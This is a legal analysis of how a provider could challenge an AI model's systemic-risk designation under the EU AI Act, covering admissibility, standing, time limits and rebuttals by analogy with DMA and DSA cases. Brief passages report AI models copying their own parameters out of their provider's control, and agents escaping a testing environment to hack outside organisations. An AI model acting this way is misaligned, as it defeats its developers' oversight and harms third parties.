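# Challenging an AI Model's Systemic-Risk Designation in the EU Courts

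## The designation, the Commission's powers and the EU courts

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots or recruitment tools. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, the trained models that companies build into those products and that can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act calls anyone who develops such a model and places it on the EU market a "provider". Providers have some duties on documentation and copyright. Those with the most capable models have considerably more duties, because the Act treats these models as posing systemic risk.

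Systemic risk here means large-scale harm that follows from a model's high capabilities and wide reach. Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, help with building chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces Chapter V through its AI Office. A provider who thinks its model's systemic-risk status is wrong can contest it with the Commission and, if that fails, go to the EU courts in Luxembourg. No such court case was publicly known by early December 2026. Anyone preparing one has to reason from related laws, chiefly the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA), under which companies have been challenging Commission designations since 2023.

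### Two paths to the status

A model can acquire systemic-risk status automatically or by decision. Under Article 51(1)(a), the status applies automatically to any general-purpose model with "high impact capabilities". Recital 111, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Because such capabilities are hard to measure directly, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them, unless shown otherwise, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations), according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

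A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the compute threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The legal count is broader because recital 111 also includes the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

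The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The notification may include a rebuttal arguing that the model should exceptionally be exempt from the status. In its published answers to frequent questions, the Commission takes the position that the extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even if it has not yet responded to the rebuttal. A provider on this path can therefore be subject to all the extra duties without the Commission having taken a decision that the provider could challenge in court.

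The definition of high-impact capabilities moves whenever the best models improve, but the compute threshold is a fixed figure from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Many of those will be nowhere near the frontier, and their providers have the most natural complaint, which is that their models exceed the threshold but don't meet the definition it is meant to reflect.

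The other path is a Commission decision, which is what "designation" strictly means. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those on the automatic path, even if its training compute falls below 10^25. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, an advisory body of 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, if a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model that presents systemic risks, the Commission may designate the model once it finds out.

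For designations under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces. In substance they are:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data, measured for example in tokens;
- (c) the amount of training compute, or a proxy for it such as estimated cost, training time or energy use;
- (d) the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each;
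- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use;
- (f) whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the annex presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it;
- (g) the number of registered end users.

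The annex doesn't weight its criteria, and the only cut-off it sets is 10,000 business users. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, designation rests on "an overall assessment" of the criteria. So a small model could in principle qualify because of its autonomy and tool use, or a technically unremarkable one because of its reach. This gives the Commission considerable discretion and leaves a provider few fixed standards for showing that the Commission was wrong.

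### What the status costs a provider

Article 55 adds four duties to those that apply to providers of every general-purpose model. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and intrusion. The Commission reads the reporting duty broadly enough to cover serious security breaches, including cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the provider's control.

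Systemic-risk status also removes three exemptions for open-source developers. A provider that releases a model under a free licence, with its parameters public, normally does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies building on the model or, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

A provider can show compliance by following the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, or by justifying other adequate means to the Commission. Neither route removes the model's systemic-risk status. In the Commission's view, safeguards may make a systemic risk acceptable, but the model still presents that risk.

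The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026, as its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, lists the Commission's main powers: it can demand documentation under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. These can include restricting a model's availability in the EU or withdrawing it from the market.

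Article 101 backs these powers with fines of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes EUR 500 million. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, noted that a provider can be fined for refusing an information request, even if it has not broken a safety duty. Before August 2026, a provider that disputed the status and quietly ignored Article 55 risked rather little. The same conduct could now be very expensive, so a formal challenge looks more attractive.

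Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 need to comply only from 2 August 2027. The Commission counts every version that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as the same model, so a product launched today under a new name may still qualify for the later date. Outsiders often cannot tell whether it does, because this can depend on unpublished details of the training.

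### What the 2026 Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), widely known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation is best known for postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems, and it changed little for systemic-risk models. The amending text that the Council of the EU (2026) published goes from Article 50 straight to Article 56, so Articles 51 to 55 are unchanged. Those articles contain both paths, the 10^25 presumption, the notification and rebuttal procedure, the four extra duties, and the Commission's power to update the Annex XIII criteria. Stan's report on the fines, published a week after the Omnibus took effect, still gives the same ceiling.

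The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether codes of practice are adequate, instead of approving them through an implementing act. The Omnibus's recitals describe such codes as having "limited legal effect", with no presumption that a provider who follows one complies with the law.

The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems built on a model from the same provider. A company that trains a model and sells a chatbot built on it will therefore often face one authority for both. Under the new rules on inspections of such systems in the Council of the EU text, only the Court of Justice of the European Union may review the legality of the AI Office's decisions. This restates an older principle that national courts cannot annul the acts of EU institutions.

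### The General Court, the Court of Justice and Article 263

The Court of Justice of the European Union is an institution made up of two courts, the General Court and the Court of Justice. The General Court is the first to hear companies' cases against the Commission, and it examines both the facts and the law. The Court of Justice hears appeals from the General Court on points of law only. In some appeals, an Advocate General, a member of the Court of Justice who does not sit as a judge in the case, publishes a reasoned opinion before the judges rule. The judges often follow the opinion, but it does not bind them.

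A provider's normal route is an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which asks the court to void an act of an EU institution. The article names five grounds, or four for lawyers who count the two kinds of infringement as one:

1. Lack of competence means that the institution, or the official who acted for it, had no legal power to adopt the act.
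2. Infringement of an essential procedural requirement covers serious failures in how the institution reached its decision, such as giving inadequate reasons for it.
3. Infringement of the Treaties covers breaches of the EU's founding texts, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights has the same legal rank.
4. Infringement of any rule of law relating to the Treaties' application takes in breaches of ordinary EU legislation, including the AI Act itself, and of general principles such as proportionality and equal treatment.
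5. Misuse of powers means that the institution used a power for a purpose other than the one for which it received it.

Most challenges to a systemic-risk designation would probably allege infringement of the Treaties or of a rule of law relating to their application, because a Commission that misjudges a model's capabilities also misapplies Article 51 of the AI Act. Procedural complaints would be the second most common. Misuse of powers is hard to prove, and companies seldom win on it.

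An annulment removes the decision, but the court does not replace it with its own or declare the model safe. The court has broader powers over fines, which it can cancel, reduce or increase under Article 101(5) of the AI Act.

### Why the DMA and the DSA are the closest precedents

The DMA regulates "gatekeepers", companies that control an important gateway between businesses and users. The DSA places its heaviest duties on very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under both laws, the Commission designates a company or service, and the designation brings continuing obligations without any finding of wrongdoing. Disputes over these designations go to the General Court, as a dispute over an AI model's designation would. Cases under the two laws are therefore better guides to such a dispute than ordinary competition cases, in which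 the Commission usually has to establish an infringement or assess a merger.

The AI Act also resembles the DMA in its wording. Article 3(5) of the DMA lets a company above the numerical thresholds present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it should "exceptionally" escape designation, and Article 52(2) of the AI Act uses the same words. Judges tend to read matching phrases in related EU laws alike unless the context suggests otherwise, so the courts' interpretation of the DMA phrase is the obvious starting point for interpreting the same phrase in the AI Act.

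| | AI Act | DMA | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High-impact capabilities, automatically; or a Commission decision using Annex XIII | Commission decision that a company has significant impact, an important gateway service and an entrenched position | Commission decision that a service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Presumption | More than 10^25 operations of training compute | EUR 7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or EUR 75 billion in market value, plus 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users, sustained over time | None: the user count is itself the test |
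| Rebuttal | Substantiated arguments that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk | Substantiated arguments that the company exceptionally does not meet the criteria | None, though a company can dispute the count |
| Exit | Reassessment on request, from six months after a designation | Review if the facts change substantially, and at least every three years | Ends after a full year below the threshold |

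The General Court has already rejected three companies' challenges to similar designations. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, challenged its designation as a gatekeeper, and the retailers Zalando and Amazon challenged theirs as very large online platforms.

The DSA is the simplest of the three laws, and its cases are mainly useful for arguments about how to count and whether a threshold is lawful. The DMA is more useful for rebuttals. It also has a counterpart to the Annex XIII path, because the Commission can designate a company below the thresholds after a market investigation. But the evidence in DMA cases concerns turnover, users and market position, which EU judges have handled for decades. No judgment under either law has required a court to decide whether one AI model's capabilities match another's.

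The other gap is that a gatekeeper or a very large platform has its status because of a Commission decision, which can be challenged, whereas a model above 10^25 operations has its status by operation of law. For such a model, the Commission makes a decision only if the provider submits a rebuttal, or if the provider does not notify the Commission and the Commission designates the model itself. Precedents about designation decisions therefore apply directly to the Annex XIII path and with some adjustment to the automatic path.

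### The position in December 2026

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. By 5 December 2026, no such list had been found in the Commission's publications. No designation under Article 52(4) had been found either, and no case before the EU courts contesting a model's status.

Although no designation is on record, the AI Office evidently has a working idea of which providers belong in the systemic-risk category. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published on 2 December, that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler founded Prighter, a firm that acts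 as the EU representative of AI providers, and so is close to the process. The AI Office most likely identifies these providers through the automatic path and the notifications they submit.

The threshold may change. The May 2026 version of the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the 10^25 figure as "currently under review". In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised press coverage of an internal Commission note that made this review a priority for the year and lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria. But Bertuzzi found in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one, and the official text of 27 July still has the old number. A higher threshold would free some models from the presumption,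 which would spare their providers a lawsuit. Until the threshold rises, it will cover a growing number of models, and more providers will have a reason to complain.

In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Act may not cover these incidents, because they involved models escaping a testing environment, and its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The first Chapter V dispute to reach Luxembourg could well be about that exclusion, with the model's systemic-risk status as a secondary issue.

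## Which decisions can be challenged, by whom and by when

The General Court considers whether the Commission was right about a model only if the action is admissible. To be admissible, the action must challenge an act that the court can annul, the applicant must have standing (the right to bring this particular case), and the application must arrive in time.

### What counts as a challengeable act

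Under the test in *IBM v Commission* (Case 60/81, 1981), a company can challenge only a measure whose binding legal effects distinctly change its legal position. The Commission had opened competition proceedings against IBM and sent it a statement of objections, which sets out suspected infringements. IBM asked the Court of Justice to annul both steps. The court refused to hear the case because those steps merely prepare a decision. The company can raise any flaws in them when it challenges the decision itself.

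In July the General Court (2026) applied this test to three actions Apple had brought under the DMA. Apple had told the Commission in 2023 that the App Store, iOS, Safari and its messaging service iMessage met the DMA's thresholds. But it argued that iMessage was not the kind of messaging service the DMA covers and that, even if it was, it should not be designated. The Commission designated Apple for the other three services and opened a market investigation into iMessage. In February 2024 it closed that investigation without designating iMessage, but kept its finding that the DMA covers the service.

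Apple had no DMA obligations for iMessage but still challenged the Commission's finding about the service in the designation decision (Case T-1080/23), the decision opening the investigation and the decision closing it. The court held all three challenges inadmissible. Only the operative part of a decision, the articles at the end that state what the Commission has decided, can change anyone's legal position. The court reviews the reasoning only where it is the essential basis for the operative part. iMessage did not appear in the operative part, and the DMA's obligations apply only to services that do.

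Apple objected that third parties could cite the finding when asking for a later designation, and that national telecoms regulators might adopt it. The court answered that the Commission would have to assess iMessage afresh in any later review and that national regulators are free to disagree. Apple could not rely on the right to an effective remedy either, because that right does not override the conditions for bringing an action. The court did not decide whether iMessage is a regulated messaging service, although PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, summarised the ruling as confirming that it is.

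The court dismissed Case T-1080/23 in its entirety, so Apple remains a gatekeeper for the App Store and iOS. Apple had argued that its five app stores, for phones, tablets, watches, computers and televisions, were separate services and that only the iPhone store met the thresholds. The court found that all five serve the same purpose, connecting developers with users, and that Apple's evidence on how often people use each store and what they download did not change this. An AI provider that argues that versions of a model are separate models, so that some stay outside the regime, could lose on similar grounds, because the Commission does not have to accept a company's own division of its products.

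Apple had until about 18 September to appeal. After the ruling, the law firm Pinsent Masons wrote that it was not yet known whether Apple would do so.

### Article 52, step by step

A notification under Article 52(1) of the AI Act is the provider's own act, so the court cannot annul it. The court could not annul a Commission letter acknowledging the notification either, since the letter would only restate what the Act already provides.

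A provider can probably challenge the Commission's rejection of its arguments under Article 52(3), which is the act most likely to end up in court. The Commission has one reasonable objection, which is that on the automatic path the model has its status before the Commission replies, so a rejection could look like a mere statement that nothing has changed. But Article 52(3), as the European Commission reproduces it, obliges the Commission to "reject" arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated, after which the model "shall be considered" to have systemic risk, and this wording describes a decision with consequences. EU courts also generally let a company challenge a refusal if it could have challenged the measure it asked for, and accepting the arguments would have changed the provider's position by lifting the Article 55 duties.

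Under the Apple ruling, a provider that wins its case before the Commission cannot sue over the reasoning in the decision. For example, if the Commission accepts a rebuttal but writes in its reasons that the model exceeded 10^25 operations, a provider that disputes this cannot challenge it in court, even if it could cause problems for the provider's next model.

Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's reply. A provider that hears nothing can formally call on the Commission to act and, if the Commission takes no position within two months, sue for failure to act under Article 265 TFEU. The court can then declare the silence unlawful, but it cannot grant the exemption itself.

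Designation decisions are the clearest examples of acts that can be challenged. When the Commission designates a model on the Annex XIII criteria under Article 52(4), its decision creates the status and all the duties that come with it, whether the Commission acted on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The alert is a preparatory step, like the statement of objections in *IBM*, and the provider can challenge its errors once the Commission has relied on them. A designation under Article 52(1), for a model that the provider should have notified, is slightly less clear because the model may already have had the status. But the Act says the Commission "may decide" to designate such a model, and the designation would be the Commission's first formal act holding that provider to the duties, so a court seems very unlikely to refuse to review it.

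It is more doubtful whether a provider can challenge publication on the Article 52(6) list. Where a decision came first, the listing only makes it public, and the provider should challenge the decision. But a model with automatic status could be listed without an earlier decision. The provider could then argue that the court looks at the substance of an act and not its form, a principle that the General Court repeated in Apple's case. The Commission would answer that the status came from the AI Act, and that lost sales or a damaged reputation do not change the provider's legal position. After the Apple ruling, the Commission has the stronger argument. A provider that objects to the disclosure of trade secrets has a better case, because Article 52(6) protects them and publication would override that protection.

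The Commission can refuse a request for reassessment in two ways. If it re-examines the model and maintains the designation, it has taken a new decision, which the provider can challenge. If it declines to re-examine the model, it may say that its letter merely confirms the original designation, and EU courts don't hear challenges to purely confirmatory acts unless the applicant has put forward substantial new facts. Article 52(5) already requires a request to contain "objective, detailed and new reasons", so a provider whose request meets that requirement should also be able to challenge a refusal.

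### Status without a decision

A provider that notifies the Commission and files no rebuttal takes on the systemic-risk status and its duties, but has no decision to challenge. It also cannot challenge the AI Act directly. The two-month time limit expired in October 2024, and a company can challenge legislation only if it is individually concerned, which is very difficult to show when a rule applies to every developer above a threshold. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this requirement in October 2025 in *Fugro v Council*, where a Dutch company contesting the scope of a tax exclusion for shipping income lacked individual concern.

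If a provider files a rebuttal, the Commission has to accept or reject it, which gives the provider a decision to challenge. Article 52(2) allows a provider to present its arguments "with its notification", so the two-week limit for notifying also applies to the rebuttal, and the article does not provide for later arguments. A provider that may want to go to court therefore needs its rebuttal ready before the training run crosses the threshold. This is feasible because labs plan their compute long in advance, but the lawyers have to be involved early.

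A provider that didn't notify the Commission and waited for it to designate the model would also get a decision, but the provider would breach its duty to notify and risk a fine.

A provider could instead wait until the Commission enforces Article 55, by ordering corrective measures or imposing a fine, and then argue that its model never met the condition in Article 51(1)(a). This is legally possible because no earlier decision prevents it, but the provider could face the full penalty if it were wrong. A court might also refuse to consider an exemption that the provider never requested.

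A provider might be able to go to court earlier by challenging an information request under Article 91. The request has binding effects because the Commission can fine a provider for refusing to answer. If the questions concern Article 55, the provider could argue that they have no basis because its model has no systemic risk. Such a case would be narrow, because the Commission may need the same information to determine whether the model has systemic risk.

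### Who can sue

The fourth paragraph of Article 263 TFEU, quoted in Lexxion's *What Competitors Must Show in order to Be Able to Challenge*, gives standing to the addressee of an act and to anyone whom it concerns directly and individually. A relaxed rule applies to "regulatory acts", which are general rules that are not legislation, but not to a decision about one company's model. The provider is the addressee of a designation or a decision rejecting its rebuttal, so it has standing to challenge either.

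Everyone else has to show both direct and individual concern. Direct concern means that the act itself changes the applicant's legal situation and leaves no discretion to whoever implements it. Individual concern is harder to show. Under *Plaumann v Commission*, Case 25/62, the decision must affect the applicant because of attributes or circumstances that distinguish it from everyone else, much as an addressee is distinguished. The court rejected Plaumann's challenge because the decision affected it as an importer of clementines, a business anyone could enter.

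#### Competitors

Until September 2026 it was unclear whether a competitor could meet this test under the DMA. Comte (2025) pointed out in *Opera's Edge dispute raises key question* that the law gives third parties no official status even though the Commission relies on them for information. In the Edge case, the Commission had accepted Microsoft's rebuttal and decided in February 2024 not to designate the company for its Edge browser. Opera Norway, which makes a competing browser, asked the court to annul that decision.

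In *Opera Norway v Commission* (Case T-357/24), the General Court held on 2 September 2026 that the Commission's decision concerned Opera directly and individually, according to the press release *Digital Markets Act* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). The court then upheld the decision on the merits.

According to PPC Land's fuller account of the reasoning on standing, the Commission had portrayed Opera as a reluctant participant. Opera first refused to answer the Commission's questionnaire to competitors, then replied late and incompletely, and never claimed at the time that Edge was an important gateway. The court agreed that the replies were thin but found them sufficient. There was no penalty for not answering the questionnaire. The DMA also gives third parties no right to take part in an investigation unless the Commission approaches them, so the Commission could not blame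 Opera for failing to volunteer material.

The court next considered how the decision affected Opera. A designation would have required Microsoft to show Edge users a choice screen listing the main browsers, from which they could pick a default. Opera would very probably have been listed, since it already appeared on the Chrome and Safari choice screens in every member state. Its usage in December 2022 was only slightly below Edge's, and it had optimised its browser for Windows. The screen would have given Opera access to an installed base about as large as its own. Losing that chance was liable to have a substantial adverse effect on its market position, which distinguished Opera from others. The decision was also of direct concern to Opera because it took effect automatically, without further rules.

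Another rival, Ryanair, failed at the same point when it challenged the approval of state aid to the airline Condor. According to the court's summary, carried by IEU Monitoring, Ryanair had not shown a substantial adverse effect on its competitive position, so the court let it defend only its procedural rights. A third party in an AI Act case could not do even that, because Article 52 gives third parties no procedural rights.

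An AI company that wants a competitor's model designated would have trouble repeating Opera's success. Opera stood to gain a specific commercial benefit from the choice screen obligation that Microsoft avoided, but none of the Article 55 duties sends customers to a rival. The rival could argue that it bears the cost of these duties while its competitor does not. That disadvantage is real, but every other provider subject to Article 55 shares it, and it is much less direct than the lack of a choice screen.

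A challenger may also have no decision to attack. If the Commission accepted a rebuttal, that would be the counterpart of the Edge decision. But if it never considers designating a model, it has decided nothing, and Article 52(4) provides only that it "may" designate one.

#### Companies that modify the model

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the company can file its own rebuttal and receive its own decision.

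Most fine-tuning uses far less compute than that. For a company below the threshold, the designation of the underlying model may mean higher prices or a slower release, but it imposes no duty on the company, so the company is not directly concerned. A company that had already heavily modified the model when the Commission designated the original has a stronger claim to standing. It would belong to a closed group whose position the designation changed, and EU courts have sometimes accepted individual concern on that basis.

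The AI Office also takes complaints. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes one channel for the public and another for downstream providers who believe that a model's developer is breaching Articles 53 to 55. A complaint does not by itself confer standing. But the court did consider Opera's limited part in the procedure, so a rival or modifier that may want to sue later would be wise to file a complaint.

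#### Civil society groups and governments

A campaign group concerned about AI safety has almost no prospect of bringing its own action, because the whole public can share its concern. EU legislation, however, lets environmental groups ask an institution to review certain acts that breach environmental law, and they can go to court if it refuses. Agence Europe's *European Commission is asked to reconsider its objection to tuna protection measure* reported that the French group Bloom won such a case over tuna fishing. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) announced a defeat for two climate groups on the same day as the Opera ruling. The AI Act contains no similar review mechanism.

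Groups can, however, intervene in someone else's case if they have an interest in the result. The Free Software Foundation Europe and the Coalition for App Fairness both intervened on the Commission's side against Apple. An intervener can only support one of the parties, and it normally has six weeks to apply after notice of the case appears in the EU's Official Journal. Persuading a government to sue may achieve more, because member states can bring an action for annulment without showing that the decision concerns them.

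### Counting the days

An action for annulment must reach the General Court within two months. The court's rules of procedure add a fixed ten days for distance, wherever the applicant is based. For the addressee, the two months run from the day it receives the decision, which may be later than the date on the document.

If the Commission notifies a provider of a designation on 15 January 2027, the two months end on 15 March and the extra ten days end at the end of 25 March 2027, Luxembourg time. A deadline that falls on a weekend or one of the court's official holidays moves to the next working day, but 25 March 2027 is a Thursday and not a court holiday. Counting 70 days from 15 January gives 26 March, which is a day late. The period keeps running during the court's vacations, and the judges check the deadline even if the Commission does not raise it. Only unforeseeable circumstances or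 force majeure excuse a late application.

The Commission notified Apple of its gatekeeper designation on 6 September 2023. Digital Policy Alert's *General Court dismissed Apple’s challenges to gatekeeper designation* dates Apple's lawsuit to 16 November, the last possible day.

For third parties, the time limit for challenging a decision starts when the EU publishes it or, if the EU does not publish it, when they learn of it. If the EU publishes it in the Official Journal, they get another 14 days. This is why Opera could sue on 11 July 2024 (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-357/24*, 2024) over a decision of 12 February.

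The same rules may apply to the information requests that the AI Office sent on 24 August 2026. If those requests can be challenged, and the providers received them that day, the deadline for doing so was 3 November.

The application must contain the whole case. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), the General Court repeated that an application must coherently set out the essential facts and legal arguments. Opera challenged the reliability of the Commission's browser statistics only when it responded to Microsoft's intervention, and the court refused to consider the point. Ten weeks is a short time for an AI provider to turn a technical dispute about benchmarks into complete legal arguments.

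### After the deadline

Suppose that the provider does not challenge the designation by 25 March 2027, and the Commission fines it two years later for breaching Article 55. The provider can challenge the fine and argue that it complied or that the amount is disproportionate, but it probably cannot argue that the designation was wrong.

The leading case is *TWD Textilwerke Deggendorf*, C-188/92, from 1994. TWD, a German yarn maker, had received state aid that the Commission declared unlawful. The German government sent TWD the decision and told it that it could sue, but TWD did not. When the authorities later moved to recover the money, TWD argued before a German court that the Commission's decision was invalid. The Court of Justice held that a company which could without any doubt have challenged a decision, but let the time limit expire, cannot contest it later in a national court, since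 the time limit would otherwise have little effect.

TWD's dispute began in a national court, but a provider challenging its fine in Luxembourg should likewise be unable to contest its designation once the time limit for doing so has passed. Article 277 TFEU lets a party plead that an EU measure is unlawful after that time limit, but only if the measure is an "act of general application", such as a regulation. A designation addressed to one provider is an individual decision, so Article 277 does not cover it.

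Apple tried to use Article 277 to challenge a DMA rule, the duty in Article 6(7) to make iOS work with other companies' products. It argued that its designation was unlawful because it triggered that duty. The General Court held the plea inadmissible because Article 277 covers only rules on which the contested decision rests, or which have a direct legal connection with it. The Commission had designated Apple under Article 3 of the DMA and had not relied on Article 6(7). It was not enough that the designation was a precondition for the duty. Apple can still challenge the duty when the Commission takes a decision applying it, and can prompt such a decision without breaking the law by asking the Commission to examine its compliance measures.

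By the same logic, a provider contesting its designation can also challenge the rules in Article 51 or Annex XIII on which the decision is based, but must wait for a later decision enforcing the Article 55 duties before challenging those duties. Missing the deadline for challenging the designation would not affect that later challenge.

The rule in *TWD* applies only where the right to sue was beyond doubt. This could matter under the AI Act, because that right is in doubt for some steps in Article 52, such as a bare entry on the list. A provider that failed to challenge such an entry could reasonably say that it did not know it had to. It would still be safer to sue in time over anything that might be a decision. Apple did this with iMessage, challenging the same finding in all three decisions that contained it, and although it lost each time, no one can later argue that it should have sued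 earlier.

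## Rebutting the classification before the Commission decides

When a provider challenges the rejection of its rebuttal in court, the judges consider whether the Commission misjudged the arguments and evidence the provider submitted, rather than investigating the model themselves. Under the DMA, they have concluded that a company normally cannot rely in court on material it did not give the Commission. A provider that submits a weak rebuttal and hires better experts only after losing may therefore have to argue its whole case from the original rebuttal.

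### Article 52 beside Article 3(5)

Article 52(2) and (3) of the AI Act are evidently based on Article 3(5) of the DMA. They keep much of its wording, change some of it and omit a whole stage of the procedure.

| | DMA, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52(2) and (3) |
|---|---|---|
| When to argue | "with its notification" | "with its notification" |
| Quality of the arguments | "sufficiently substantiated" | "sufficiently substantiated" |
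| How often they should succeed | "exceptionally" | "exceptionally" |
| What they should point to | The circumstances in which the service operates | The model's "specific characteristics" |
| What they should demonstrate | The company does not meet the requirements for a gatekeeper | The model does not present systemic risks |
| When they fail | The Commission "may" reject them if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions | The Commission "shall" reject them if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has not demonstrated the absence of systemic risks |
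| If they are strong but not conclusive | The Commission can open a market investigation | No provision |
| Commission's time limit | 45 working days, unless it opens an investigation | None |

A market investigation is a longer inquiry, with a target of five months, in which the Commission collects evidence from the company, its rivals and its customers. It lets the Commission examine a rebuttal further before accepting or rejecting it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can only accept or reject the rebuttal.

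Article 52(2) lets a provider argue that a model presents no systemic risks "although it meets that requirement", meaning the requirement to have high-impact capabilities. On a literal reading, the provider concedes the capabilities and disputes only the risk. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models direct providers mainly to evidence about what the model can do. A careful provider will therefore argue separately that the model lacks high-impact capabilities and that it presents no systemic risks.

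### ByteDance's arguments

The first judgment on a rebuttal of this kind was the General Court's *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), Case T-1077/23. ByteDance sent its notification on 3 July 2023 and argued that it should not be designated. The Commission rejected its arguments on 5 September without opening a market investigation. ByteDance sued, obtained an expedited procedure and lost on 17 July 2024.

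In court, ByteDance no longer disputed that it met the thresholds. Its market value exceeded EUR 75 billion. TikTok had 125 million monthly end users in the EU in 2022 and more than 10,000 business users, and had exceeded both user thresholds for three years. The DMA therefore presumed that ByteDance had a significant impact on the EU market, that TikTok was an important gateway between businesses and users, and that ByteDance's position was entrenched. The parties disagreed about whether ByteDance had done enough to rebut any of these presumptions.

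On its impact in the EU, ByteDance argued that its value came mainly from China. TikTok's EU business brought in less than 5% of the group's revenue, and its EU turnover was below the DMA's alternative threshold of EUR 7.5 billion. The court held that the DMA counts a company's global value wherever it arises, because ByteDance could use value generated in China to strengthen TikTok in Europe. ByteDance had to prove that cultural or regulatory barriers prevented this, but it had filed no proof. TikTok's rapid growth in the EU suggested that no such barriers held it back.

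An AI provider could make a similar argument about compute, for example that much of what its model used went into generating synthetic data or into an inefficient training method. The AI Act counts those operations anyway, so this explanation achieves little unless the provider also shows that the model is weaker as a result.

ByteDance also argued that, unlike Meta and Alphabet, it had no "ecosystem", a set of connected services that makes it harder for users to leave and for rivals to enter. The court accepted that this could be relevant but found that ByteDance had merely asserted it. The court did not think it excessive to expect ByteDance to list its European services and describe how they fitted together, which ByteDance was in the best position to do. Even if ByteDance had no ecosystem, TikTok had reached half the size of Facebook and of Instagram within a few years, so the lack of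 one had evidently not stopped TikTok from growing.

ByteDance offered the most data for its argument about "multi-homing", the use of several competing platforms in parallel. By its figures, about 82% of TikTok's users were also on Instagram and 77% on Facebook, whereas only 48% of Instagram's users and 38% of Facebook's were on TikTok. ByteDance inferred that TikTok did not lock its users in. The court thought most of TikTok's users were probably already on Facebook and Instagram, which had been in Europe long before TikTok launched there in 2018. The same data showed that over 65% of every network's users also used two others. If multi-homing were enough to rebut the presumption, hardly any social network could be a gatekeeper. ByteDance's figures also left out how much time people spent on each service.

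ByteDance also argued, unsuccessfully, that it was a challenger. Meta's Reels and Alphabet's Shorts had copied TikTok's format and grown fast, but TikTok had kept growing too, and the court saw no reason why a former challenger could not become a gatekeeper. The court gave no weight to ByteDance's complaints that designation would burden a challenger with compliance costs and defeat the purpose of the DMA, because they addressed none of the three presumptions. Smaller AI developers will want to make the same complaint, which may persuade legislators but will not help them rebut a classification.

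The court found that the Commission had wrongly dismissed ByteDance's low EU turnover and its advertising data as irrelevant, when both could have counted alongside other evidence. It also found a breach of ByteDance's right to be heard. But it annulled nothing, because the rest of the Commission's reasoning supported the same result. The advertising data, for example, were unrepresentative anyway, because ByteDance's figures on business engagement covered only companies that had formally registered with TikTok, a small share of its business users. One good point is therefore unlikely to win a case if the other arguments are weak.

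### The burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof is on the company, but how much it has to prove was less clear. ByteDance argued that it only needed to raise doubts or make a prima facie case (one that holds up before the other side answers), and that the Commission then had to open a market investigation.

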